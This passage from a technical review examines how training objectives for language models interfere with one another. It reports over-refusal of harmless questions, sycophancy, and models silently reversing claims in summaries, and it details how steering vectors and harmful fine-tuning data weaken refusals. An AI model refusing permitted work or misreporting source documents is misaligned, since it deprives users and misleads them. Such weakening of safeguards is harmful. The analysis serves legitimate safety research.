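Qian and colleagues say that it remains an open question how to distinguish a model that recognizes the actual problem from one that merely refuses when a topic is sensitive. They could easily have run a partial check by asking harmless questions about race, gender or personal data, such as how to correct an address on one's own medical record, and counting refusals. They report no such test, and the general benchmarks, which are mostly multiple-choice, are unlikely to detect a rise in refusals of harmless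 questions.

In the sample answers, the original Qwen2 several times continues the user's question instead of responding to it, and once keeps repeating the same sentence. This is typical of a chat model that receives text without its usual conversation format. If the format was missing throughout the test, the original scores would understate how well the model behaves in normal use, and part of SPIN's gain might come from getting it to act as an assistant again.

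### Side effects of general preference training

Developers usually train on broad preference data and hope that more specific kinds of good behaviour, such as protecting privacy, follow. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) tested whether this happens in Llama-7B and three Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

They trained four models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They first used supervised fine-tuning to teach each model to imitate the preferred answers. They then trained one copy with DPO and another with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that uses a reward model. They tested the models before training, after the first stage and at the end. The changes below are relative to the score before training, averaged over the four models and both methods.

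| Test | What the score counts | Overall change | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Worst of five continuations of a provocative sentence | Negligible | Slight rise in the first stage, then a fall |
| Stereotypes | Agreement with 1,152 biased statements | Up 150% (worse) | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Ethics | Failure to recognize 983 wrong actions as wrong | Down 31% (better) | Both stages |
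| Truthfulness | Correct answers to 817 multiple-choice questions | Down 25% (worse) | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Privacy | Disclosure of details the user had called private | Up 12% (worse) | PPO and DPO |

The data plausibly explain the toxicity result. Imitating the preferred answers could make a model somewhat more toxic, since 5.7% of them were highly toxic. Learning to favour them over the rejected answers, of which 8.6% were highly toxic, could undo that increase.

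The stereotyping score rose from below 0.4 to above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means agreeing with every statement. Li and colleagues suggest that the helpfulness data made the models sycophantic, meaning inclined to agree with whatever the user says. An even simpler possibility is that the models may just have become readier to say "yes". That is always the bad answer on the stereotype test, where the model has to say whether it agrees with a statement, but always the good answer on the ethics test, where it has to say whether an action is wrong. Saying "yes" more often would therefore worsen the stereotype results and improve the ethics results, which is what happened. Adding statements that reject stereotypes to the first test and morally acceptable actions to the second would have exposed a bias toward "yes".

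The privacy test is similarly ambiguous. The user gives the model personal details, says they are private, and then asks for one of them. Li and colleagues think preference training made the models more willing to comply with the latest request without teaching them why privacy matters.

Li and colleagues also tried to trace each change to particular training examples with influence functions, which estimate how a loss would change if one example were given more weight. The estimate is essentially a dot product between two gradients, adjusted for the curvature of the loss surface. This is closer to the theory of gradient conflict than SPIN is, but it compares a training example with the change in the model's answers, not one safety objective with another. Examples that a person would expect to be harmful mostly received the expected scores. Li and colleagues propose removing such examples,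 but they didn't retrain a model without them to test this.

This training directly rewarded privacy or penalized stereotypes only where the raters happened to care about them. The interference therefore came from a general objective, and a developer might reduce it by choosing different data, without correcting gradients.

### Newer models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) cites these results as evidence that preference training can worsen bias and privacy. Tests on newer models show more mixed results, although most use different measures.

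The closest in design is by Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, who trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on the same Anthropic data. To measure covert racial bias, they gave the model the same message in African American English and in Standard American English and compared which personality traits and jobs it associated with the speaker. DPO and two other preference methods barely changed the overall pattern on Llama 3, and neither did DPO on Mistral. Supervised fine-tuning beforehand made the associations harder to shift, whereas in the earlier study it caused most of the rise in stereotyping. The two findings are compatible if preference training mainly changed how readily models agree with users and left their underlying associations alone. (Barnhart and colleagues used LoRA and a general instruction dataset for the supervised stage, which may also matter.)

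The OLMo models, whose developers release checkpoints from each stage of training, allow a more direct look at this:

- *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports almost no change for OLMo 2 1B on CrowS-Pairs, which checks whether a model finds a stereotyped sentence more probable than a slightly altered one. The score was 0.591 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.599 after DPO, and between 0.594 and 0.598 during the reinforcement learning that followed.
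- *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that bias in the 7B Instruct model fell from 4.4 after supervised fine-tuning to 3.4 after DPO and 2.7 at the end. These scores come from questions whose text gives enough information to answer without relying on a stereotype.
- *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that OLMo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high.

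In OLMo 3, DPO coincided with much more agreement but less bias on a test that doesn't ask for agreement. This supports the sycophancy explanation, though nobody seems to have run the original stereotype test on these checkpoints. The amount of sycophancy also depended on how the developers built the preference pairs, which again suggests that the data is the cause.

DPO also had the side effect of undoing some of the safety gain from OLMo 3's supervised fine-tuning. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often the 7B models gave unsafe answers on the SORRY-Bench benchmark. In the Instruct version, supervised fine-tuning lowered the rate from the base model's 39.0% to 3.0%. DPO then raised it, and it was 3.9% after the final stage.

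Kini and colleagues studied training that turns an ordinary chat model into one that reasons at length before answering. They compared reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with the chat models they were made from. Distillation, which trains a model on the output of a stronger one, reduced leaks of personal information from 22.4% to 5.1% when the prompt included examples of refusing. It also raised the rate of stereotyped answers to ordinary prompts from 4.9% to 10.5%. This resembles Qian and colleagues' finding that privacy improved while fairness worsened, although Kini's models were trained for reasoning rather than privacy.

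Here too, some of the privacy gain may reflect a general reluctance to answer, since the distilled models refused 32.0% of harmless questions about ethics, compared with 0.5% for the originals. Among the other training methods, reinforcement learning raised stereotyping further, to 14.4%. Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples left stereotyping about the same, at 4.5%, but raised the leak rate in the same privacy test to 82.7%.

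Kini and colleagues suggest that such losses come from broad drift in the model's behaviour, which they measure by how improbable the new model's answers are under the old one. Supervised fine-tuning caused the most drift and the largest rise in toxicity, from 17.7% to 41.9%. But on the same kind of prompts, distillation caused slightly more drift than reinforcement learning (357 against 346) and raised toxicity less, to 20.3% rather than 31.4%. The drift figures come from 1.5-billion-parameter models and the toxicity figures are averages over several sizes, so the comparison is rough. Even so, the amount of drift doesn't seem to determine which behaviours get worse.

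## Truthfulness and refusal

Making a language model more truthful can also make it refuse fewer harmful requests. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found this trade-off in Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*. They argue that it arises because some components produce both refusals and hallucinations, which are false statements by a model that has access to the correct facts. Most of their evidence comes from altering a trained model while it runs. Those experiments involve no joint training, so they can't show whether the gradients of the two goals conflict.

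They first tested two existing methods for making models more truthful. ITI strengthens certain attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention layer. TruthX shifts the model's internal state in a direction that a separate network has learned to associate with truth. Both methods improved results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They also raised the attack success rate on AdvBench and StrongReject, two collections of harmful requests. Mahmoud and colleagues report the same trend for ITI on three Llama 2 chat models, which answered between 9% and 26% of the AdvBench requests. They give no figures for the unmodified versions of these models, so it's unclear how much of this compliance was caused by ITI.

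### Steering towards true answers

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Steering adds a fixed vector to them, which changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights. To find such a vector, Mahmoud and colleagues trained the model to give wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions. They used rank-1 LoRA, which can change a layer's output only by adding a multiple of a single vector. Adding this "hallucination direction" should produce more false answers, and subtracting it should produce more true ones.

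| Amount subtracted | TruthfulQA accuracy | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

Mild steering did little harm to safety but also did little to improve truthfulness. At a strength of 2, accuracy was only 1.2 percentage points above the original model's. Increasing the strength from 2 to 3 improved accuracy by another 4.6 points but raised attack success on AdvBench by 25.7 points.

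The sudden jump might mean that steering has to overcome a margin in favour of refusing, or that strengths of 3 and above damage the model more generally. Two of the paper's three sample answers from the steered model open with malformed words, "I'm't" and "I'm'd", although the text that follows is mostly fluent. Accuracy was still rising, so any damage can't have been total. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't steer with a random vector of the same length or measure general ability at each strength.

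Steering for unrelated traits can weaken refusals too. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models towards traits such as openness and self-awareness. Depending on the trait, attack success rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. They compared each steering vector with the model's refusal direction, the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests. In every model but the smallest, the cosine between the two explained at least 85% of the variation in how steering changed attack success. A truthfulness vector could therefore weaken refusals simply because it points partly against the refusal direction. Mahmoud and colleagues computed a refusal direction for another purpose but don't report its cosine with their vector.

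*Steering Externalities* (2026) compares two kinds of steering on the same Llama model. Steering it to be more compliant raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 4% to 36%. Steering it to write in JSON, a data format, moved the activations for some harmful requests into the region that harmless requests normally occupy. This shift does not show that writing in JSON fundamentally conflicts with safety.

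At least some of the damage steering does to refusal is avoidable. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, searched for a single direction to remove from a steering vector so that the model would refuse harmful requests again. They limited how much the removal could change the intended effect or increase refusals of harmless requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average attack success rate was 1.5% without steering, 12.5% with it and 2.3% after the removal. Removing the standard refusal direction instead lowered the rate only to 10.8%, which fits other evidence that refusal depends on several directions. They tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness, so their results don't show whether truthfulness can be separated from refusal in the same way.

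Truthfulness may not be a single direction either. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) describes training models to decline questions they would otherwise answer with a hallucination. For one type of hallucination, the trained model declined only 33% of new questions, apparently because its internal states varied too much from one question to the next.

Mahmoud and colleagues' definition of truthfulness is also a problem. It includes "minimizing unnecessary suppression of information", so a model can count as more truthful because it refuses less, even if it isn't more honest. In their example, the original model refuses to discuss a question about race and crime. The answer they label truthful gives six crime rates and attributes them to the FBI, but every rate ends in 44.6 or 44.9, so the model probably invented them.

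### Switching off attention heads

To explain the trade-off, Mahmoud and colleagues switched off attention heads one at a time. Using 800 TruthfulQA samples, they scored each head by how far the log-probability of the wrong answer fell without it, minus the fall for the right answer. If the log-probability falls by 0.5 for the wrong answer and 0.2 for the right one, the head scores +0.3 and counts as a hallucination head because it favours the wrong answer. They found refusal heads in the same way, using 157 harmful requests with a refusal and a harmful answer as the two options.

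Steering towards truthfulness reduced the influence of both kinds of head, and the researchers describe the overlap between the two lists as notable. When they switched off the top 20 overlapping heads in the unsteered model and gave more weight to heads that don't support refusal, attack success rose substantially.

This is good evidence that those heads support refusal, but the researchers had chosen them partly for that reason. To show that the heads also cause hallucinations, the researchers would need to find that switching them off improves TruthfulQA results, and they report no such test. They also didn't try switching off 20 random heads, or 20 that matter only to refusal.

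The overlap is hard to interpret without a count. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so if each list had 100, about ten would appear on both by chance. Both tests also asked the model to answer "A" or "B", so some heads could matter in both only because they handle this format. The choice of requests may also have exaggerated the link, because steering had already overcome the model's refusal on all 157. And as with the weights that SPIN removes, a component can matter to two goals that don't require opposite changes to it.

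### Protecting refusal during fine-tuning

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to fine-tune a model without weakening its refusals. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. A feature is more likely than an attention head to correspond to a single behaviour, since heads often take part in several unrelated ones. They trained the autoencoder on the attention heads' output across a billion tokens (words or word fragments) of web text and chat, with about 80 features active at a time.

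The method then works as follows:

1. Run the model on about 200 harmful requests with its own refusals, and on 500 commonsense questions paired with wrong answers.
2. Use gradients to estimate which features contribute most to the refusals and which to the wrong answers.
3. Discard features that matter to both and keep those specific to refusal.
4. At every fine-tuning step, project the gradient so that the update is orthogonal to all the refusal features.

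Unlike PCGrad, this method never computes the gradient of a refusal loss. It blocks all movement along the chosen features, including any that would strengthen refusal. It doesn't guarantee, even to first order, that refusal stays intact, and it leaves the features discarded in the third step unprotected. If the method still works, refusals and hallucinations may share heads but depend on largely separate features within them.

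The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on commonsense questions. They then repeated this after adding harmful instructions and answers equal to 10% of the original examples. They compared their method with ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA, and three existing ways of preserving safety: SafeLoRA, SaLoRA and SAP. Accuracy in the table is the average over seven language tests.

| Method | Accuracy, clean data | AdvBench attack success, clean data | Accuracy, harmful examples added | AdvBench attack success, harmful examples added |
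|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.7% | 9.2% | 69.3% | 86.0% |
| LoRA | 76.4% | 2.9% | 75.4% | 55.2% |
| SafeLoRA | 73.3% | 3.5% | 75.4% | 41.0% |
| SaLoRA | 54.8% | 1.4% | 45.9% | 12.1% |
| SAP | 63.3% | 14.0% | 64.3% | 2.9% |
| Protected refusal features | 75.1% | 0.6% | 73.6% | 4.0% |

Before fine-tuning, accuracy was 67.2% and attack success was 0.8%. Two averages in the table differ from the paper's, which are 56.15% for ordinary fine-tuning on clean data and 38.97% for SaLoRA. The seven scores behind them average 68.7% and 54.8%, so the claimed gain of about 19 points over ordinary fine-tuning is closer to 6.

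The fairer comparison is with LoRA, which the new method also uses. On clean data there was little damage to prevent, since LoRA's 2.9% is about 14 requests out of 500, compared with 3 for the new method. With harmful examples in the data, the protection made a large difference, though accuracy was about two points lower. In the paper's best-controlled comparison, the researchers protected 100 random features per layer instead, and attack success was 40.0%. Restricting the updates therefore helped somewhat, but most of the benefit came from choosing the right features.

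The comparison with other safety methods is less convincing because the researchers ran those methods with default settings. After training on clean data, SaLoRA scored 19.7% on the commonsense test, no better than guessing among the five choices per question. On Qwen2.5-7B with harmful examples added, SAP almost matched the new method, with an attack success rate of 0.4% against 0.0% and nearly the same accuracy.

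These experiments trained for commonsense reasoning and, in one version, harmful behaviour, so they don't test the trade-off with truthfulness. Accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions rose from 34.8% to 36.5% after training on clean data, but that gain is about 14 questions out of 817 and could easily be chance.

Testing whether gradient conflict weakens refusals would take a training experiment. Researchers could train one copy of a model on refusal data alone, another on refusal and honesty data, and a third on refusal data plus an equal amount of unrelated text, recording the cosine between the objectives' gradients throughout. If only the honesty data weakened refusals, and the cosine was consistently negative, gradient conflict would be a plausible cause. If the unrelated text weakened refusals just as much, the problem would be fine-tuning in general.

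### Unfaithful summaries

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied how training affects another kind of honesty, faithfulness in summaries. The researchers asked models to summarize documents that made false or offensive claims. A faithful summary reports such claims as the document states them, though it may add a separate disclaimer. The models often softened, corrected or reversed the claims, frequently without telling the reader.

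Researchers wrote 940 pairs of documents, each averaging 264 words and presenting its claim as the conclusion of a large study. The documents in a pair differ only in their claim. For example, one might conclude that infants should sleep on their backs, and the other that they should sleep on their stomachs. Each model summarized every document in one sentence, and another language model judged whether the summary was faithful. In a check of 100 outputs, its verdicts on faithfulness always matched the majority of five human raters.

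The main measure is the gap between how often a model is faithful to claims it agrees with and how often it is faithful to claims it rejects. The rest of the document stays the same, so its length and difficulty can't explain the gap. Across 22 models and checkpoints, the gap ranged from 3.8 percentage points for Tulu-3 8B after supervised fine-tuning without safety data to 32.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The average gap was close to zero on contested opinions, where models should have no firm belief.

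A large gap can come from refusals rather than silent changes. On safety topics, Claude Sonnet refused to summarize 46.6% of the documents it disagreed with and silently reversed the claim in only 1.3%. Tulu-3 70B after DPO silently reversed 46.9%, which is worse for readers because they can at least notice a refusal. Silent reversals may be rarer in practice. Zahraei and colleagues tested seven models on 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation and found only 2 silent reversals in 4,592 responses. Most unfaithful summaries weakened the claim instead.

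Public checkpoints of Tulu-3 and OLMo-3 show when the gap appears. The table gives it in percentage points.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Final reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

The gap at least doubled during DPO in all four models. On safety topics, Tulu-3 70B's rate of silent reversal rose from 6.2% to 46.9% during this stage. Honesty and harmlessness therefore seem to diverge mainly during preference training, although supervised fine-tuning already produces some of the gap. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the preference data label faithful summaries of harmful claims as the worse answer. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of DPO from the effect of its data, and they didn't measure gradients for honesty and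 harmlessness.

Zahraei and colleagues also trained their own models from Llama-3.1-8B, with and without safety examples. After DPO, removing the safety examples reduced the gap on safety topics from 40.4 to 32.9 points, but it also lowered the model's score on safety tests from 80.1 to 48.4. The gap on factual and mathematical claims grew from 20.8 to 25.0 points. Zahraei and colleagues call safety training a primary driver of unfaithfulness on safety topics, but about four fifths of the gap on those topics remained without it.

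Much of the gap therefore looks like a general tendency to correct claims that the model treats as false. A model that changes "the Sun orbits the Earth" in a summary corrects the astronomy but misreports the document, and this error has nothing to do with harmlessness. Scores from the Tulu-3 reward model support this interpretation. It scored the faithful answer higher in 78.6% of pairs on safety topics, but in only 23.1% of pairs about simple factual falsehoods. However, these pairs came from fixed templates, and a second test with real model outputs found no significant preference either way on safety topics.

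A model can write a summary that is both faithful and safe by reporting the claim and adding a separate warning. Gemma-3 27B did this for 24.4% of the safety documents it disagreed with. Telling models to report only what a document states can backfire by ruling out such warnings. This instruction lowered Gemma-3 12B's faithfulness from 86.7% to 80.1% on claims it rejected.

Changing the preference data worked better. Zahraei and colleagues repeated only the DPO stage of Tulu-3 8B with 1,119 pairs that favoured faithful summaries, and the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. They didn't test whether the retrained model still refused harmful requests, so the change that made it more honest may also have made it less harmless.

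## Helpfulness and harmlessness in reward models

Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict in the reward model that scores a language model's answers, before anyone trains the language model. If a developer trains one reward model on comparisons for both objectives, that model combines them into a single score that hides the trade-off. Training the language model on that score then produces one gradient instead of one per objective, so a rule such as PCGrad has no conflicting gradients to correct.

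### One reward model for two goals

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) tested how much performance reward models lose when trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together. They used about 161,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They started from six small language models, three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. From each model, they trained reward models on helpfulness, on harmlessness and on both, using three random seeds for each, which made 54 reward models in total.

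The table shows how often the reward models gave the best answer the highest score on tests from three public benchmarks. The averages weight every test equally.

| Test | Harmlessness only | Helpfulness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests, should refuse | 95.8% | 0.2% | 41.6% |
| XSTest, should refuse | 98.7% | 11.5% | 86.1% |
| XSTest, should answer | 5.8% | 91.4% | 63.9% |
| AlpacaEval, easy pairs | 17.8% | 87.4% | 88.4% |
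| Average of 8 harmlessness tests | 70.8% | 30.5% | 60.6% |
| Average of 17 helpfulness tests | 43.9% | 51.3% | 50.4% |

Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that helpfulness and harmlessness interfere substantially with each other. The mixed models were about 10 points worse than the harmlessness models on harmlessness tests, but only about one point worse than the helpfulness models on helpfulness tests. The most worrying result is the drop on dangerous requests, from 95.8% to 41.6%.

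However, the harmlessness models favoured refusals almost regardless of the request. On XSTest's harmless questions that contain alarming words, they preferred the proper answer only 5.8% of the time. Averaged over the two XSTest rows, the harmlessness models scored 52% and the helpfulness models 51%, about what a model would get by always preferring refusals or always preferring answers. The mixed models scored 75%, so joint training taught them a distinction between harmful and harmless requests that neither dataset taught on its own.

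The interference may also depend on model size. For SmolLM2, the mixed model's deficit on the harmlessness average shrank from 18.6 points at 135 million parameters to 8.3 at 360 million and 0.4 at 1.7 billion. This would fit the smaller models lacking capacity, but GPT-2 showed no similar trend, with deficits of 13.2, 9.2 and 11.6 points. Even the largest SmolLM2 did worse on dangerous requests, at 69.0% against 99.7%, but better results on harmless requests offset nearly all of that in the average.

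Tanwar and Atanasova tried only one mixture of the two datasets. A larger share of harmlessness data, or a larger weight on its loss, might have moved the mixed models towards refusal. Without those runs, it's hard to tell whether the objectives really conflict or the weighting was poorly chosen.

When at least one of the single-goal models was right, the mixed model was also right 62% of the time on harmlessness tests and 57% of the time on helpfulness tests. This is a demanding standard, because if one model always preferred refusals and another always preferred answers, at least one of them would be right on every XSTest pair.

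### Neurons that matter to both goals

To look for a cause, Tanwar and Atanasova examined neurons, the individual units in a model's feed-forward layers. They ran each single-goal model on its own data, averaged every neuron's activation and listed the top 10%. The helpfulness and harmlessness lists overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for neurons drawn at random in the same proportions from each layer. (They define overlap as the neurons on both lists divided by those on either. By that definition, 50% would put 6.7% of all neurons on both lists, but they report under 5%, so the figure may really be the share of each list.)

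They then switched off neurons in the mixed models by setting their activations to zero. The table gives the change in average accuracy, in percentage points.

| Neurons switched off | Harmlessness tests | Helpfulness tests |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists | −10.0 | −4.4 |
| On the harmlessness list only | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| On the helpfulness list only | 0.0 | −0.8 |

The neurons that are highly active in both the helpfulness model and the harmlessness model matter most to the mixed models. But these neurons may simply be important to everything the model does, so this doesn't show that the two goals require different things from them.

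In a second, more direct experiment, the researchers copied the activations of these neurons from a single-goal model into the mixed one and checked whether accuracy on each test rose or fell. A test scored +1 if the helpfulness and harmlessness activations moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. For neurons on both lists, the average was −0.50 on harmlessness tests, compared with +0.38 for random neurons. This is reasonable evidence that the two kinds of training put different content in the same neurons. On helpfulness tests, however, the average was −0.04, which shows almost no consistent opposition.

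Tanwar and Atanasova also argue that each goal's neurons suppress the other goal. When they switched off the harmlessness neurons in the harmlessness models, accuracy fell by 27 points on XSTest requests that a model should refuse and rose by 27 points on those it should answer. But accuracy had started at 98.7% and 5.8%, so any damage that made the models' choices more random would have pushed both figures towards 50%. The scores the models gave to good and bad answers did move closer together, which is consistent with this explanation.

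Like Qian and colleagues' work on privacy and fairness, the study didn't compare the gradients of the two losses.

### Trade-offs and differences in phrasing

Vu and colleagues call a label conflict informative when it reflects a real choice between goals and uninformative when it reflects little more than phrasing. They illustrate the difference with pairs of answers scored by separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives the first answer's score minus the second's.

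| First and second answers | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A senator's supposed home address; a refusal | +10.09 | −45.38 |
| A refusal to help with phishing that offers a lawful alternative; a bare refusal | +16.87 | −6.19 |
| Two refusals to give the address, with the same ending | −0.25 | +2.69 |
| Two bare refusals to help with emotional manipulation | +1.98 | −2.62 |

The first two pairs are informative. In the phishing example, the first answer gains much more helpfulness than it loses in harmlessness, so the pair shows a good compromise between the two. The model learns almost nothing from the last two pairs about being both helpful and safe. In the study's experiments, a larger score difference makes a label more certain, and a difference of 0.25 gives odds of only 56 to 44.

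Vu and colleagues' method, OGC-DPO, chooses which labels to buy when labelling is expensive. It buys each label separately, for one pair of answers and one objective. A small model for each objective estimates *p*, the probability that the label will favour the first answer. The further *p* is from *q*, the probability implied by the model in training, the more the label should change that model. OGC-DPO favours labels that have a large gap between *p* and *q* and also push the weights in directions the objective's earlier labels haven't covered.

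This favours conflicting pairs without a special rule for them. If *p* is 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, at least one gap is 0.35 or more for any *q*. When the objectives agree, both gaps can shrink to zero as the model learns.

The researchers trained three models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on prompts from three datasets, buying 1,800 labels in each case. Conflicting pairs made up 50% to 60% of the selection on PKU-SafeRLHF, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness. The share was 29% to 44% on UltraFeedback, with four objectives, and 58% to 80% on HelpSteer, with five. Excluding conflicting pairs and spending the same budget on other pairs lowered the average reward in all nine combinations of model and dataset, with the largest drops on PKU-SafeRLHF.

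OGC-DPO also beat random selection. With Qwen3.5-9B on PKU-SafeRLHF, its average reward was 10.72, compared with 9.37 for random selection, and its reward on the weaker objective was 6.74, compared with 5.43. On the other two datasets, the gains were often no larger than the variation between evaluation runs.

These results seem to contradict *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, where performance fell as the share of conflicting pairs rose. One possible reason is that OGC-DPO can obtain a label for only one objective on a pair. The pair still counts as conflicting, but the model never trains on the opposite label. Vu and colleagues also didn't test removing only the uninformative conflicts, so the benefit of keeping the informative ones is an inference. The reward models that supplied the labels also scored the results, although GPT-4o provided a separate comparison with the untrained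 models.

### Separate reward and cost models

The main response to this problem is to keep the signals separate until the language model is being trained. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they had to give one overall preference. Some of the conflict in a combined label therefore comes from confusion about what the annotator should value.

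Annotators also marked each answer as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. The researchers trained a reward model *R* on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model *C* on the harmlessness rankings and safety marks. The cost is positive for harmful answers and negative for safe ones. Training then aims to

maximize the average of *R*, subject to (average of *C*) + *d* ≤ 0

where *d* sets how strict the limit is. To solve this, Dai and colleagues write *J*ᴿ for the average reward and *J*ᶜ for the average cost plus *d*, and turn the constraint into a penalty:

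minimize over the model's weights, and maximize over λ ≥ 0: −*J*ᴿ + λ*J*ᶜ

The multiplier λ is the weight on harmlessness. Training alternates between updating the model and updating λ, which rises while the model breaks the limit and falls once it meets it. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which applies the method to models that handle images as well as text, gives the update as

ln λ (new) = ln λ + αλ*J*ᶜ

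where α is a learning rate and a moving average of recent costs supplies *J*ᶜ.

At any moment, Safe RLHF is still optimizing a weighted sum. In the earlier two-weight example, suppose honesty, with gradient (4, 0), replaces the reward, and refusal, with gradient (−1, 1), replaces the cost. At λ = 1, a step makes refusal worse. If refusal is below the required standard, λ keeps rising, and once it passes 2, each step improves refusal. Safe RLHF adjusts λ based on the measured outcome, without comparing the gradients, so it can leave a conflict unresolved when the model is already safe enough.

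The limit applies only to the average cost. Dai and colleagues first wrote it to cover every answer, but relaxed it because that was hard to enforce. With *d* = 0, if 95 answers have a cost of −1 and five have a cost of +10, the average is −0.45, so the model meets the limit despite five very harmful answers. The cost model also makes mistakes, and a version trained on data from all rounds correctly classified 85.8% of answers as safe or unsafe.

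Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B in three rounds. They collected new preferences in each round and, starting with the second, added prompts from deliberate attacks. By human judgment, harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and helpfulness also improved. This result reflects the new data as much as the multiplier.

A better test of the multiplier compares it with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one goal but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but GPT-4 still rated them worse than Safe RLHF. The researchers didn't try weights between 2 and 5 or retrain with λ fixed at its final value. A well-chosen fixed weight might have recovered much of the gain, as with the gradient rules in image models.

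Later methods mostly change the constraint or how they enforce it. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several others. HC-RLHF requires the model to meet the safety limit with high confidence, RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs rather than the average, and SafeDPO solves the problem by supervised learning. The paper's method, LARA, leaves the weights unchanged and balances reward and cost as the model generates text. This avoids conflicting weight updates, but the trade-off between the goals remains.

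### What developers disclose

OpenAI has published more than most developers about how it combines safety and helpfulness rewards. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), a language model checks each answer for specific features, such as whether it contains an apology. The researchers use these checks to fit a safety reward, which they combine with the score of a reward model trained only for helpfulness.

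Multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores, as Yuan and colleagues did for GPT-5, has an effect similar to a changing multiplier, but the weights are set separately for each answer. If an answer scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, raising safety by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the reward, while raising helpfulness by 0.1 adds only 0.02. The helpfulness score also credits refusals that offer useful alternatives, so the two goals conflict less often.

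Yuan and colleagues compared this approach with training the model simply to comply or refuse, using two models that were otherwise alike. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% of the other's. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. An automated grader rated the new model slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit activity. The experiment changed the example answers as well as the reward, so it doesn't show how much the multiplication contributed.

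Other developers have disclosed less. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, reviewed public documents on six model families and asked, among other things, how developers set priorities when objectives conflict:

- **OpenAI:** Labellers for InstructGPT put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Chalkidis found nothing on priorities for GPT-4 or later models.
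- **Anthropic:** Early research collected helpfulness and harmlessness data separately and adjusted their weights afterwards.
- **Meta:** People writing example answers for Llama 2 put harmlessness first on risky prompts. For Llama 3, Meta tested different proportions of adversarial, borderline and helpful examples.
- **Google:** The first Gemini report mentions a particular focus on safety without explaining how training enforced it. Chalkidis found nothing for Gemma.
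- **Alibaba:** Chalkidis found nothing for Qwen.

Yuan and colleagues add that, according to Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, training favoured answers that complied with policy and were more helpful.

The training section of OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra says that reinforcement learning helps the model follow safety policies, but doesn't explain how OpenAI combines the rewards. The card also reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, even though Astra is more robust to jailbreaks and does better on alignment tests. Safety results can therefore move in different directions between models, but this comparison doesn't show whether one training objective harmed another.

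In these accounts of training, no developer reports using PCGrad, CAGrad or any other gradient correction method, though developers may use such methods without publishing them. The techniques they do describe act earlier, on the labels, the data mixture or the reward.

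## Whether opposing gradients explain lost safety

In the few studies that measured gradients while language models lost safety or helpfulness, the objectives' gradients usually opposed each other only weakly. Choosing data or weights with less conflict reduced the damage in several experiments but didn't prevent it. The measurements are hard to interpret because noise moves the cosine similarity between gradients towards zero and conflict can appear after training has begun.

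### Training on one goal and then another

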